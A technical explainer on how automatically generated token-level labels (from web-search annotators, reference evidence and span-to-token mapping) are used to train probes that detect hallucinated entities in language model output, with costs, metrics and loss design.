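# Automatically generated token labels for training hallucination probes

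## What a token-level hallucination probe is trained on

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, write text by predicting one small piece, or token, at a time. The result usually reads well even when it is wrong, and researchers call a fluent passage that is wrong or unsupported a hallucination. A hallucination probe is a small classifier for detecting such passages from the language model's internal state. At each token the model writes, the probe estimates the chance that the token belongs to a false statement. It is trained on texts in which every token is already labeled right or wrong. People can label tokens, but slowly, so researchers have turned to automatic methods, whose mistakes end up in the probe's training data.

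### Tokens, hidden states and the linear probe

A token is a piece of text from a fixed vocabulary, such as a whole word, a fragment of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse et al., 2025), a benchmark for checking claims in model output, gives the example of the price "$1,699", which takes up four tokens: "$", "1", "," and "699".

For each token, the model computes a vector of several thousand numbers and updates it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then adds another vector computed from the result. The vector after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. Because attention draws on all earlier tokens, the hidden state of a town's name in a biography also reflects the user's question, the subject of the biography and the preceding sentences.

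There is some reason to expect these numbers to contain some information about whether a statement is true. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which reports on probes trained on five openly available models, cites earlier work that found directions in this space corresponding to whether a model recognises a person or thing. Those directions also influence whether the model answers a question or declines.

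The simplest probe is linear. For a token with hidden state h, it computes

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h. The product w · h is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any total z to a value between 0 and 1. For example, totals of −2, 0 and 2 give 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88. The result, p, is the estimated probability that the token is part of a hallucination.

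Training fits w and b without changing the language model, called the target model. Each token in the training text has a label y, which is 1 inside a hallucination and 0 elsewhere. Training adjusts the weights to reduce cross-entropy, a penalty equal to −log p for a token labeled 1 and −log(1 − p) for a token labeled 0. The labels are the only information about truth that training uses, so if a correct date is labeled 1, the weights shift to give similar dates a higher score.

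Obeso and colleagues place the probe 95% of the way through the model's layers. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters, the probe reads a hidden state of 4,096 numbers per token, so it has 4,097 parameters. The target model computes the hidden states anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation and can flag a token as soon as the model produces it.

### Wrong about the world and wrong about a document

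"Hallucination" can mean a factual error, which is wrong about the world, or unfaithfulness, which is a departure from a text the user supplied, such as an article to summarise. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes them by defining faithfulness relative to the provided source and factuality relative to world knowledge. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes how, as models became more capable, many researchers came to use the word simply for fluent content that is factually wrong.

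An output can be true but unfaithful to its source. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) trained probes to detect unfaithfulness in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* In their example passage, a man named Deckard can now buy his wife, Iran, a Nubian goat. The summary "Deckard can purchase a goat in Iran" contradicts the passage. The sentence "A Nubian goat is a British domestic goat breed" is true, but it still counts as a hallucination because the passage neither states nor implies it. Conversely, a summary that repeats an article's mistake is faithful but false.

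*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares faithfulness to a reference with factual correctness as labeling criteria, using questions that come with a short reference answer. The two criteria give the same label when the model gives only the right answer, when it adds a false detail, and when its core answer is wrong. They give different labels when the model answers correctly and adds a true detail that the reference lacks, because only the faithfulness criterion counts that detail as a hallucination. This matters for anyone who wants to reuse labels, since a probe trained on faithfulness labels would learn to flag some true statements.

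The rest of this report is mainly about factual errors. It also uses evidence from research on unfaithfulness, because that field has more hand-labelled text. Such evidence is labelled wherever it appears.

### Why a long answer needs labels on its tokens

A single label is enough for a one-line reply to a trivia question. The probes in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) take the hidden state at one position, before the answer or near its end, and return one probability for the whole answer.

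A single label doesn't work well for longer text, which can mix correct and incorrect details. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, use a sentence from a generated biography: "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia." The date is right, but the place is wrong. Labeling the whole sentence "hallucinated" trains a token-level probe to treat the correct date as an error, while labeling it "correct" trains the probe to accept the wrong place.

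Generated text often mixes supported and unsupported claims. In *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), people split biographies written by ChatGPT into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and checked each fact against Wikipedia. Biographies averaged about 35 facts and sentences averaged 4.4. On average, 58% of a biography's facts were supported, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. At those rates, biographies with no errors must be rare, so the label "contains an error" would hardly distinguish biographies from one another.

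Labelling single tokens can require arbitrary choices. If the price "$1,699" is wrong, it is arbitrary whether the dollar sign and comma are labelled wrong too, since both could appear in the correct price. Dentan and colleagues avoid this choice by labelling claims. Obeso and colleagues label entity spans, which are runs of consecutive tokens that name a checkable detail such as a person, date, number or citation. A span has definite edges in the text, and a probe can score it as the model writes it, whereas a claim can be scored only at the end of the sentence. Tokens outside every span are background tokens, labelled 0. It is still unclear how far a span's label should apply to each token inside it, because in "born in 2002" perhaps only the last two digits are wrong.

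### How to score a probe

A probe outputs probabilities, so a user who wants warnings must choose a threshold above which a span is flagged. For example, suppose each entity span is scored by the highest probability among its tokens. Five hallucinated spans score 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.45 and 0.30, and ten correct ones score 0.70, 0.50, 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05. A threshold of 0.55 flags three hallucinated spans and one correct span.

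| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of hallucinated spans that the probe flags | 3 of 5, or 0.60 |
| False positive rate | Share of correct spans that the probe flags | 1 of 10, or 0.10 |
| Precision | Share of flagged spans that are hallucinated | 3 of 4, or 0.75 |
| R@0.1 | Recall at the threshold where the false positive rate is 10% | 0.60 |
| AUC | Chance that a random hallucinated span scores above a random correct one | 44 of 50 pairs, or 0.88 |

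AUC needs no threshold. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Unlike precision, AUC doesn't depend on how rare errors are. If the example had a hundred correct spans with the same spread of scores, recall, false positive rate and AUC would not change. But the probe would flag three hallucinated spans and ten correct ones, so precision would fall from 0.75 to 0.23.

The linear probe that Obeso and colleagues trained on Llama-3.3-70B reached an AUC of 0.87 on long answers. Its R@0.1 was 0.65, which means that when it wrongly flags one in ten correct entities, it still misses about a third of the hallucinated ones. Entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about its next token, reached an AUC of 0.71 on the same text. The test used automatic labels as the correct answers, so labeling errors affect the scores as well as the training.

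### Why people cannot label enough text

The best-known human-checked entity-level dataset is HalluEntity, which Yeh and colleagues built from the biographies in *FActScore*. ChatGPT, then GPT-3.5, wrote 157 biographies in response to 183 requests and refused the rest. Human annotators had already marked each atomic fact as supported, not supported or irrelevant, and Yeh and colleagues merged the last two into "false". They then gave GPT-4o two worked examples and had it divide each biography into short units and transfer the fact labels to them. Where two facts differed in one detail, that detail took the label, while shared or neutral words such as "he" and "on" counted as true. The researchers checked and corrected the output by hand.

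The dataset contains 18,785 labelled units, about 120 per biography, and 15% of them are hallucinated. The units are called entities, but they include prepositions and commas. Hallucinations are more common in informative words, affecting about 31% of proper nouns and 36% of numbers, compared with 12% of prepositions and similar words. They are also more common late in the sentence, with a rate of 9% in the first six words and 36% in the last six.

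Yeh and colleagues used the set to test five scores that detect hallucinations from token probabilities alone, without training on labels. The best score, run on Llama-3-8B, had an AUC of 0.78. At the threshold that best balanced precision and recall, its precision was 0.38, so most of the text it flagged was correct.

HalluEntity is useful as a test set, but it is tiny for training data and covers only biographies. Obeso and colleagues trained on about 25,000 annotated answers, including 8,000 long ones from each of their two main models. HalluEntity's 157 examples are about 2% of 8,000. Combining test sets does not close the gap. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) tried to combine all the available test sets in which people had marked hallucinated spans, and got 6,461 examples. Only 567 of those are open questions or biographies, where the model had no source text to work from. The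 rest, about nine tenths of the collection, are summaries, translations and other outputs that annotators judged against a supplied text, so their labels concern unfaithfulness to that text.

More answers can be labelled by hand, but the cost grows with the number of facts to check. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to check one biography, at freelance rates of $15 to $25 an hour. At that price, labelling 8,000 answers would cost $32,000, and a researcher who wanted examples from a new model or subject would have to pay for labelling again. Dentan and colleagues measured labelling speed under easier conditions, with short answers and a Wikipedia page supplied for each question. Their annotators checked roughly 350 claims an hour and needed about 100 hours for the whole collection, while two language models did the same work for around $50. Even at 350 claims an hour, checking 8,000 answers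 with 35 facts each would take 800 hours.

Having one person read each response once is also not enough. In their work on unfaithfulness, CH-Wang and colleagues had to revise their guidelines after a pilot round with 17 annotators. Three people then labelled each example, and a token counted as hallucinated if at least two of them marked it. Their agreement on whether a response contained any hallucination was still only moderate, between 0.39 and 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is full agreement.

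Automatic labels are attractive because they are much cheaper than hand labels. Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, paid an estimated $535 for GPT-4o to mark hallucinated spans in a dataset of about 70,000 answers. They estimated that hand-labelling the question-answering part of an earlier dataset, about 6,000 answers judged against supplied documents, cost roughly $3,000. By these estimates, the GPT-4o labels were more than sixty times cheaper per answer.

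Automatic labels can come from several sources. A second language model, the annotator, can look up each entity in an answer on the web. When the correct content of a text or the answer to a question is already known, comparing the target model's output with it reveals the errors. Agreement among repeated samples from the target model can substitute for fact-checking. Unlabelled output may also have enough structure to separate true statements from false ones. What each kind of label measures, and on which facts it tends to be wrong, limits what a probe can learn from it.

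## Checking each entity with a language model and web search

In September 2025, Obeso and colleagues built a pipeline that labels details by looking them up with a language model and web search. They published the labels so that other researchers could train probes without paying for the searches again. Two later teams modified the pipeline. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, split the annotator's job in two and labelled about five million details. A group at the Portuguese institute INESC-ID replaced the web search with reference evidence.

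### Questions that draw out checkable errors

A probe needs training text with many hallucinated details and many correct ones of the same kind. Ordinary questions may produce few of either, because a model can answer in generalities. Obeso and colleagues began with LongFact, a set of 2,280 questions that Jerry Wei and colleagues published in 2024 for studying the accuracy of long answers. The answers were often vague, so Obeso and colleagues built LongFact++, a set ten times larger with four kinds of question.

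| Kind of question | Approximate number | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 20,000 | Claude Sonnet listed 1,000 narrow subjects, and a language model wrote 20 questions on each |
| Citations | 1,000 | Prompts on research topics that ask for references throughout the answer |
| Biographies | 500 | Prompts about notable people, from Min and colleagues' work on biographies |
| Legal cases | 500 | Templates filled with cases from Wikipedia's list of landmark US court decisions |

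The subjects are deliberately narrow. Writing about the replication of viral DNA in herpesviruses requires naming enzymes and genes, while a subject like "medicine" would lead to a general essay. The legal cases, however, are famous ones, because the target models often refused to answer when Obeso and colleagues asked about obscure cases, and a refusal contains nothing to label. The legal part of the training text therefore leans towards cases the models would discuss.

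Every question ends with the same suffix, taken from Wei and colleagues, which asks for "as many specific details and examples as possible". The answers therefore contain names, dates and amounts for the annotator to check, and the model often supplies details it hasn't learned. Errors are probably more common in these answers than in everyday use. This makes labeling more efficient, but a probe's precision will be higher on this text than on text where errors are rare.

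LongFact++ contains only questions. Each target model writes its own answers of up to 2,048 tokens, at a setting that makes it almost always choose the most likely token. Obeso and colleagues collected 8,000 long answers from each of the two Llama models and 2,000 each from Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B. They kept another 2,000 questions for testing.

### What the annotator does with an answer

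The annotator is Claude Sonnet 4, a model Anthropic released in May 2025, and it has access to web search. It receives the question, the whole answer and instructions for four steps in one prompt.

1. Find the people, organisations, locations, dates, events, quantities and citations in the answer, and copy out the shortest span that names each one. For example, the span should be "Sarah Chen" and not "Dr. Sarah Chen from MIT".
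2. Search the web for each span.
3. Label the span "Supported" if the search confirms it, "Not Supported" if it appears to be wrong or made up, and "Insufficient Information" if the available evidence cannot settle the matter.
4. Return the spans in their order of appearance, each with its label and a short note on the reason.

An entity has to be correct in its context as well as real. If an answer credits a discovery to a chemist who exists but had no part in it, the chemist's name is an error. Language models often put a real name or a plausible year in the wrong place, and checking only whether an entity exists would miss most of those mistakes.

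Obeso and colleagues tell Claude to overlook small technicalities and concentrate on details that the target model has plainly made up, which may lead Claude to label a slightly wrong detail "Supported". They also tell it to be sceptical of very specific or obscure details, and to choose "Insufficient Information" rather than guess when neither its own knowledge nor the sources confirm a detail. This makes Claude less likely to label true but little-known details "Supported". The wording also allows Claude to accept a detail from memory, so a "Supported" label does not guarantee that a web page confirmed it.

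For training, Obeso and colleagues label both "Not Supported" and "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated (1). A detail that no web page mentions therefore gets the same label as one that a web page contradicts, even though missing evidence is a much weaker reason to call something false.

A program then searches the original answer for an exact match to each returned span and discards any span without one. This check is useful because the annotator is itself a language model and sometimes hallucinates. For example, Obeso and colleagues write that Claude might flag the size of an investment by Accel Partners in Facebook when the answer never mentioned Accel Partners. Exact matching removes these invented spans, but a span that passes can still have the wrong label.

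### One sentence through the pipeline

This invented example shows how the steps apply to one sentence. A user asks a target model about the composer Marta Ellingsen, and the answer includes the sentence "She grew up in Bergen, began composing in 1931 and studied with Per Dahl." The sentence has three entities, and the annotator also returns a fourth span by mistake.

| Span returned | Search result | Annotator's label | Training label |
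|---|---|---|---|
| Bergen | An obituary says she grew up there | Supported | 0 |
| 1931 | The obituary gives 1934 | Not Supported | 1 |
| Per Dahl | No page names her teachers | Insufficient Information | 1 |
| Oslo Conservatory | None | Not Supported | Discarded, because the sentence does not contain it |

Bergen is a real city, 1931 is a real year and Per Dahl may well be a real musician, so these labels depend on whether each entity is correct in context. If Dahl did teach her, the probe is trained on a wrong label for his name. The remaining tokens, such as "She grew up in", are background tokens and get the label 0 without a check. Their weight in training depends on the design of the loss.

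### Why the labels are on entities

Earlier methods checked long answers claim by claim. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published with LongFact in 2024, breaks an answer into atomic claims and judges each one against evidence retrieved from outside sources. Obeso and colleagues accept that this kind of checking is thorough, but they argue that it is hard to train a probe on the results.

Claim-level labels are hard to map to tokens because the method rewrites the answer. To check the invented sentence, it might first produce three statements: "Marta Ellingsen grew up in Bergen", "Marta Ellingsen began composing in 1931" and "Marta Ellingsen studied with Per Dahl". Each is easier to search for because it can stand alone, but none is a string in the original answer. If the second is false, its label covers a name that the target model didn't write at that point, and the method doesn't determine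 whether the error lies in "began", "composing" or "1931". The probe reads the hidden states of the original tokens, so someone has to map the label back to them. Yeh and colleagues needed hand corrections to do this for HalluEntity, which would be impractical for thousands of long answers.

Obeso and colleagues also note that one sentence can produce tens of claims, each needing several searches and calls to a language model. An entity already appears in the text of the answer, so its label applies directly to its tokens.

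Their argument for focusing on entities assumes that a false claim usually contains a made-up or misused entity. Many do, but sometimes the entities are all real and the error is in how the claim relates them. For example, one span in their data is "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The academy exists, so any mistake is in saying that a particular person joined it that year. In such cases Claude tends to mark the whole phrase, despite the instruction to keep spans minimal. These long spans are a minority, as the median span has 5 tokens and nine in ten have 13 or fewer. Dates, people and organisations are the most common types.

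Some errors may get no span. If an answer says that a drug raises blood pressure when the drug lowers it, the sentence may contain no name, number or date for the annotator to pick out. Its tokens are then labeled 0 as background, and the probe learns to treat the error as correct text.

### Extraction first, then verification

In *Features as Rewards* (February 2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues applied the method on a much larger scale. Their target model was Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, and they wanted probes that used little enough compute to score its text throughout a long training run meant to reduce its hallucinations. They kept the LongFact++ questions and the suffix asking for details, but had Gemini 2.5 Pro annotate the text in two stages.

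In the extraction stage, Gemini reads the answer without web search and lists everything that someone could check. Its instructions are to include a span when in doubt and not to judge accuracy. Finding details and judging them are separate steps because an annotator that does both in one call can silently skip details that are hard to verify, and each skipped detail ends up as background text.

Gemini must also choose spans that occur only once in the answer. If "MIT" appears three times, an exact match cannot show which occurrence a label refers to, so Gemini has to choose a longer span, such as "MIT researchers". The spans in this dataset are often longer for that reason, and also because Prasad and colleagues ask for any specific assertion as well as names and numbers. One example in their prompt marks "achieving 86.4% on the MMLU benchmark". They call such a span an entity, but it is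 closer to a short claim in its original wording.

In the verification stage, Gemini receives the question, the full answer and up to ten spans at a time, and must search the web for each span. Batching the spans reduces cost. Gemini may not rely on its own knowledge alone, a stricter rule than the one Obeso and colleagues gave Claude. It judges each span separately, but in context. The prompt's example is "Clifford is a small, red dog", about a storybook dog that is enormous. The span "red" is supported because the colour is right, but the whole sentence is not supported because the size is wrong.

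Gemini verifies every span twice, in independent runs. Prasad and colleagues keep a label only if both runs produce it, and otherwise change it to "Insufficient Information". In the invented sentence, the name Per Dahl would get this label if one run found a concert programme that lists him as Ellingsen's teacher and the other found nothing. Repeating the check doubles the number of searches. It removes mistakes that vary from run to run, such as those caused by an unlucky search query, but not mistakes that Gemini makes every time, for instance because it always trusts the same unreliable website.

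The questions numbered 21,064, and Gemma answered each four times. After losses from technical errors, 76,849 answers remained, with 4,973,769 labelled spans.

| Label | Spans | Share | Average per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 3,256,282 | 65.5% | 42 |
| Not Supported | 1,139,809 | 22.9% | 15 |
| Insufficient Information | 577,678 | 11.6% | 8 |

Prasad and colleagues count only "Not Supported" spans as hallucinated, so their answers contain about 15 hallucinations each. Under Obeso and colleagues' merged definition, the same answers would contain about 22, and the share of hallucinated spans would rise from 22.9% to 34.5%. A third of those hallucinations would be spans that Gemini could not settle or on which its two runs disagreed. Probes trained on two datasets built by nearly the same method can therefore learn noticeably different things, and the datasets' error rates are not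 comparable.

### Reference evidence in place of web search

An annotator doesn't need to search if someone supplies the evidence. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano used this approach in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (August 2026) to train a detector called InnerExpert. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small feed-forward networks (experts) and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The detector's inputs are summary measures of this process, such as how evenly the router weights the experts and how much the chosen experts' outputs differ, along with measures available from any language model.

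The training questions come from RealTime QA, a running collection of questions with reference evidence, and date from January 2024 to December 2025. Many concern events after the target model's training data ends, so the model is likely to make something up without help. The target model answers every question twice, once with the evidence in its prompt and once without. Another model, GLM-5.1, then compares each answer with the evidence. It returns one label for the whole answer and a list of the hallucinated passages, copied exactly. Any token that overlaps a listed passage gets the label 1, and all others get 0.

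This is simpler than web search, and the annotator can't fail to find a page it already has. But the labels only show whether the answer agrees with the evidence. If the evidence were the obituary in the invented example, GLM-5.1 would have good reason to list "1931", but it would list "Per Dahl" only if it treats unmentioned details as errors. A detail can be unfaithful to the evidence without being false, which is the distinction between the two meanings of hallucination.

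GLM-5.1 lists only the hallucinated passages, so the labels also do not distinguish details that it checked and accepted from words that it had no reason to check. Another weakness is that the answers written with evidence are mostly the correct ones, so a detector could score well partly by learning to recognise answers written with a document rather than true statements.

Fonseca and colleagues tested InnerExpert on two mixture-of-experts models and five datasets. Its AUC was as high as 0.91 for detecting whether an answer contained a hallucination, but no higher than 0.76 for identifying which tokens were hallucinated.

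### What probes trained on these labels can do

Besides the linear probe, Obeso and colleagues trained a probe with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights in the target model's layers. The adapters train together with the probe to make the hidden states more useful for detection. The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B, along with the best of three scores that measure the model's uncertainty and need no training labels.

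| Test set | Linear probe, AUC | Linear probe, R@0.1 | With adapters, AUC | With adapters, R@0.1 | Best uncertainty score, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| LongFact++ | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA (short trivia answers) | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

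The first three rows measure agreement with Claude's labels, while TriviaQA and MATH have known answers. TriviaQA questions were also part of the training mixture, so MATH is the most independent test. MATH solutions have no entities to check and the probes weren't trained on such problems, yet the linear probe reached an AUC of 0.86. The probe seems to have learned something about correctness in general, and not only how to spot names that Claude would fail to find. The evidence is weaker for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, where the linear probe scored 0.85 on MATH but an uncertainty score based on repeated sampling did equally well.

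On LongFact, the adapters reduce the share of missed hallucinations from about a third to just over a quarter. Obeso and colleagues also tested a probe on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, by making the model stop and decline to answer whenever the probe's score passed 0.5. Without the probe, Llama-3.3-70B attempted 76% of the questions and answered 28% of those correctly. With the probe, it attempted 19% and answered 50% of those correctly. The share of all questions answered correctly fell from about 21% to about 10%, so the probe prevented many wrong answers but also about half of the right ones.

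The adapters also have a drawback, because they change the model that writes the text. On Llama-3.1-8B, the default settings gave an AUC of 0.89, but GPT-4.1 chose the adapted model's answers over the original's only 34% of the time. Adding a strong penalty for departing from the original model's predictions raised that to 53%, with almost no loss of AUC. A linear probe avoids this problem because it leaves the model unchanged.

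Prasad and colleagues split detection between two probes, matching the two stages of annotation. The localization probe is a small transformer that takes the hidden states from one layer of Gemma and estimates, for each token, whether it belongs to the same entity as the token before it. These estimates determine the spans. The classification probe then takes the hidden states across a whole span, from two layers, and estimates the chance that the span is hallucinated. It uses attention to weight some tokens more than others. Because it needs the complete span, it produces a score slightly later than a probe that scores each token as it appears.

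On validation data the classification probe reached an AUC of 0.94. This is not directly comparable with the 0.90 for Llama-3.3-70B, because the target model, the span boundaries and the definition of a hallucination all differ. The 0.94 also assumes that Gemini has already found the spans, whereas in live use the localization probe has to find them, and the hidden states come from a version of Gemma changed by further training. Under those conditions, with a threshold of 0.7, 88% of the flagged spans were real hallucinations according to Gemini, and the probes caught 61% of all hallucinations. In an answer with about 63 checkable details, that is roughly ten hallucinations caught, six missed and one false alarm.

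Labels on one model's text can be useful for training a probe on another model. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe on Mistral-Small-24B as it processed answers written by Llama-3.1-8B, and the probe's AUC was within 0.02 of that of a probe trained on Mistral's own answers.

Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, also reused the published data, but replaced the linear probe with a small neural network on Qwen2.5-7B. They report an AUC of 0.95 on LongFact, against 0.90 for a linear probe. There is reason to doubt these figures. For both probes, the reported accuracy is identical to the AUC to four decimal places, which would be very unlikely for two different measures. Their linear probe also scores well above the 0.84 that Obeso and colleagues obtained with a linear probe on the same model.

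### What the labels cost

Annotating one answer of one to two thousand tokens cost Obeso and colleagues about $0.70 and took about 45 seconds. The price is roughly a sixth of the $4 that Min and colleagues paid for a hand-checked biography. At $0.70 each, the 22,000 long answers in the training data cost about $15,400. This is still expensive for automatic labelling, since Rykov and colleagues paid less than one cent per answer for GPT-4o labels.

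Probes can work well with fewer labels. For Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B, Obeso and colleagues used 2,000 annotated answers per model, or about $1,400 worth, and probes with adapters reached AUCs between 0.87 and 0.89 on LongFact. The probe for Llama-3.1-8B, trained on all 25,000 examples, also reached 0.89. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison shows only roughly how much more labels help.

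Goodfire's published costs are for the next stage, in which the probes replace Gemini as the judge during further training of Gemma, but they allow a rough estimate for the labelling. Prasad and colleagues give the price of web search with Gemini 2.5 Pro as $35 per thousand requests. Verifying five million spans twice, in batches of ten, would take about a million requests if each batch counts as one. The search fees would then be around $35,000, or about $0.45 per answer, before any charge for the text that Gemini reads and writes.

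Once the labels are paid for, the resulting probes can score text very cheaply. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the judge for the first 300 steps of Gemma's training would have cost at least $344,064. Using probes cost $3,818 in computing time, about 90 times less. *Features as Rewards*, a plain-language summary on Goodfire's website, puts the probe cost lower, at roughly $2,500 for about 360 steps. With either figure, the saving would cover the estimated search fees for the labels several times over.

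## Turning marked spans into a training target for every token

The annotation pipelines output a list of labeled strings copied from an answer. A probe trains on tokens, so a program has to find each string in the answer, work out which tokens it covers, and assign a target to every token, including tokens outside the strings. These choices affect which part of a false detail the probe learns to flag and what it learns from errors that the annotator missed.

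### From strings to tokens

An exact match gives the positions of a string's first and last characters in the answer. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can give the same positions for each token, and comparing the two shows which tokens the span covers. The edges often don't line up, because many tokenizers include the space before a word in the word's token. The span "Bergen", for example, begins one character later than the token that contains it. A rule that counted only tokens wholly inside a span would lose the first token of most spans.

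The overlap rule that Fonseca and colleagues use avoids this, because it gives a token the label 1 if the token shares even one character with a hallucinated span. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, apply the same rule in TokenHD, a pipeline for finding errors in mathematical reasoning. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which counts a whole word as hallucinated only if more than half of its characters lie in a span. If an annotator marks only the "86" in "86.4%", the overlap rule labels every token containing either digit as hallucinated, while the stricter rule labels the whole figure correct, because the span covers two of its five characters. The rules differ only at the edges of spans, so the choice between them matters most for short spans.

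Marked spans can be turned into token labels only if they copy the answer's wording exactly. In TokenHD, four language models, called critics, copy out the passages they consider wrong, but they often change the formatting of a formula or a paragraph break. To repair these fragments, Min, Pang and colleagues give another model, o4-mini, the original answer and ask it for the exact passage each fragment came from. A program accepts a repaired fragment only if it occurs in the answer, and sends the rest back for up to three rounds.

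| Critic | Fragments that match at once | Fragments that match after repair |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 26.57% | 96.43% |
| QwQ-32B | 44.18% | 97.46% |
| o4-mini | 83.19% | 98.74% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.66% | 99.45% |
| Average | 64.25% | 98.10% |

Obeso and colleagues discard unmatched spans instead. This is safe when the annotator has invented the span. But if the annotator found a real error and paraphrased it, the error's tokens are labeled 0 as background, so the probe trains on them as correct text. With an annotator like the weakest critic in the table, this would happen to almost three quarters of the errors it found. Repair is also risky, because the program checks only that the repaired passage exists, not that it is the passage the critic meant. An invented fragment could be attached to a similar but correct sentence.

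### Why one label does not fit a whole span

The simplest way to fill in the targets is to copy each span's label to all its tokens. Obeso and colleagues illustrate the problem with this method using the span "born in 2002", which has the tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02". If the person was born in 2005, only "02" is wrong, but copying the label also marks "born" as an error, before the model has written a year.

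Elsewhere in the training text, "born" appears in correct spans with the label 0. When tokens with nearly identical hidden states have different labels, the score that minimises cross-entropy is the share of them labelled 1. If 30% of birth dates are false, the best score for "born" is about 0.3, whether or not the date that follows is right. Training on "born" therefore does little to help the probe detect false dates, except where the hidden state already shows that the model hasn't learned the date.

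Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, tested how well entropy and similar scores separate hallucinated tokens from correct ones at different positions in a span. They used RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the passages of model output that departed from a supplied text, so their results concern unfaithfulness to that text. They calculated the scores from recomputed next-token probabilities for four models. Entropy had an AUC close to 0.8 for the first token of a span, but every score they tried was only slightly better than guessing for later tokens. A likely reason is that many tokens are plausible at the start of a made-up name, but few are after its first token.

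These scores come from the model's output probabilities. A probe reads hidden states, which may still reflect the earlier uncertainty, so it could do better on later tokens. The first-token advantage also varied widely between responses.

In "born in 2002" the informative token is the last one, while in Snel and Oh's spans it tends to be the first. Both can be true if the useful signal appears where the model commits to a specific detail, since that token's position depends on where the annotator starts the span. In that case, no fixed position always holds the informative token. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) gives the first token of each hallucinated span its own class, separate from the tokens that follow. One of its test sets, with answers by the small model TinyLlama, has 707 first tokens and 18,288 later ones, an average of about 27 tokens per span. The first-token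 class covers about 2% of all tokens, and in a span like "born in 2002" it would mark "born".

Copying a label to every token does more harm when the marked unit is larger. Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026) had only sentence labels for one dataset in *CORTEX*, a hallucination detector for answers based on retrieved documents, so they marked every token of a hallucinated sentence as hallucinated. If a sentence has a correct date and a wrong place, these labels train a detector to treat both as wrong.

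Min, Pang and colleagues provide some evidence that coarse scores make token-level detection less accurate. They took models that rate each step of a mathematical solution and copied each step's score to all its tokens. On 500 problems, the larger of these models, with 72 billion parameters, had a token-level F1 of 35 (F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100). TokenHD's 8-billion-parameter detector, trained on token labels, reached 65. The step-rating models were built for a different task, so the gap overstates the effect of copying alone.

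### A loss that needs only one high score in a false span

Obeso and colleagues keep the copied labels but train the probe on two penalties at once:

loss = (1 − ω) × Σ wᵢ × CE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω × Σ CE(yₛ, max pᵢ in s)

CE is the cross-entropy penalty. The first sum, the token-wise term, compares the copied label yᵢ of every token i in the answer with the probe's score pᵢ, weighted by wᵢ. The second sum, the span-max term, compares the label yₛ of each annotated span s with only the highest score among the span's tokens. The number ω, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms.

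Suppose the probe gives the four tokens of the false span "born in 2002" the scores 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. These scores are close to ideal because only the wrong digits score high.

| Token | Score p | Token-wise penalty, −log p | Upward push, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| born | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.9 |
| in | 0.1 | 2.303 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.609 | 0.8 |
| 02 | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.1 |
| Sum | | 6.32 | |

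The last column shows how strongly the penalty pushes up z, the total that the probe feeds into the sigmoid. The token-wise term pushes hardest on "born" and "in", the tokens that are least informative about the error. The span-max term uses only the highest score, 0.9, so its penalty is 0.105 and it does not push up z for the other three tokens.

For a correct span, the span-max penalty is low only if every token scores low, whereas one high score is enough for a false span. If "born in 2002" were true and the probe gave the same scores, the penalty would be −log(1 − 0.9), or 2.303. Training would lower the score of "02" until another token had the highest score, and then lower that one too.

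An untrained probe's scores are nearly arbitrary, so the highest one in a span may belong to any token, and the span-max term would reinforce that token whether or not it was informative. The token-wise term gives every token a signal from the beginning, so Obeso and colleagues start with ω at 0 and raise it to 1 over training. They took this schedule from work on classifiers that block jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They also weight entity tokens, those inside any annotated span, at 10 and all other tokens at 1. With that weight, the loss on the false span in the example is 63.2 at the start of training, about 31.7 when ω is 0.5, and 0.105 at the end.

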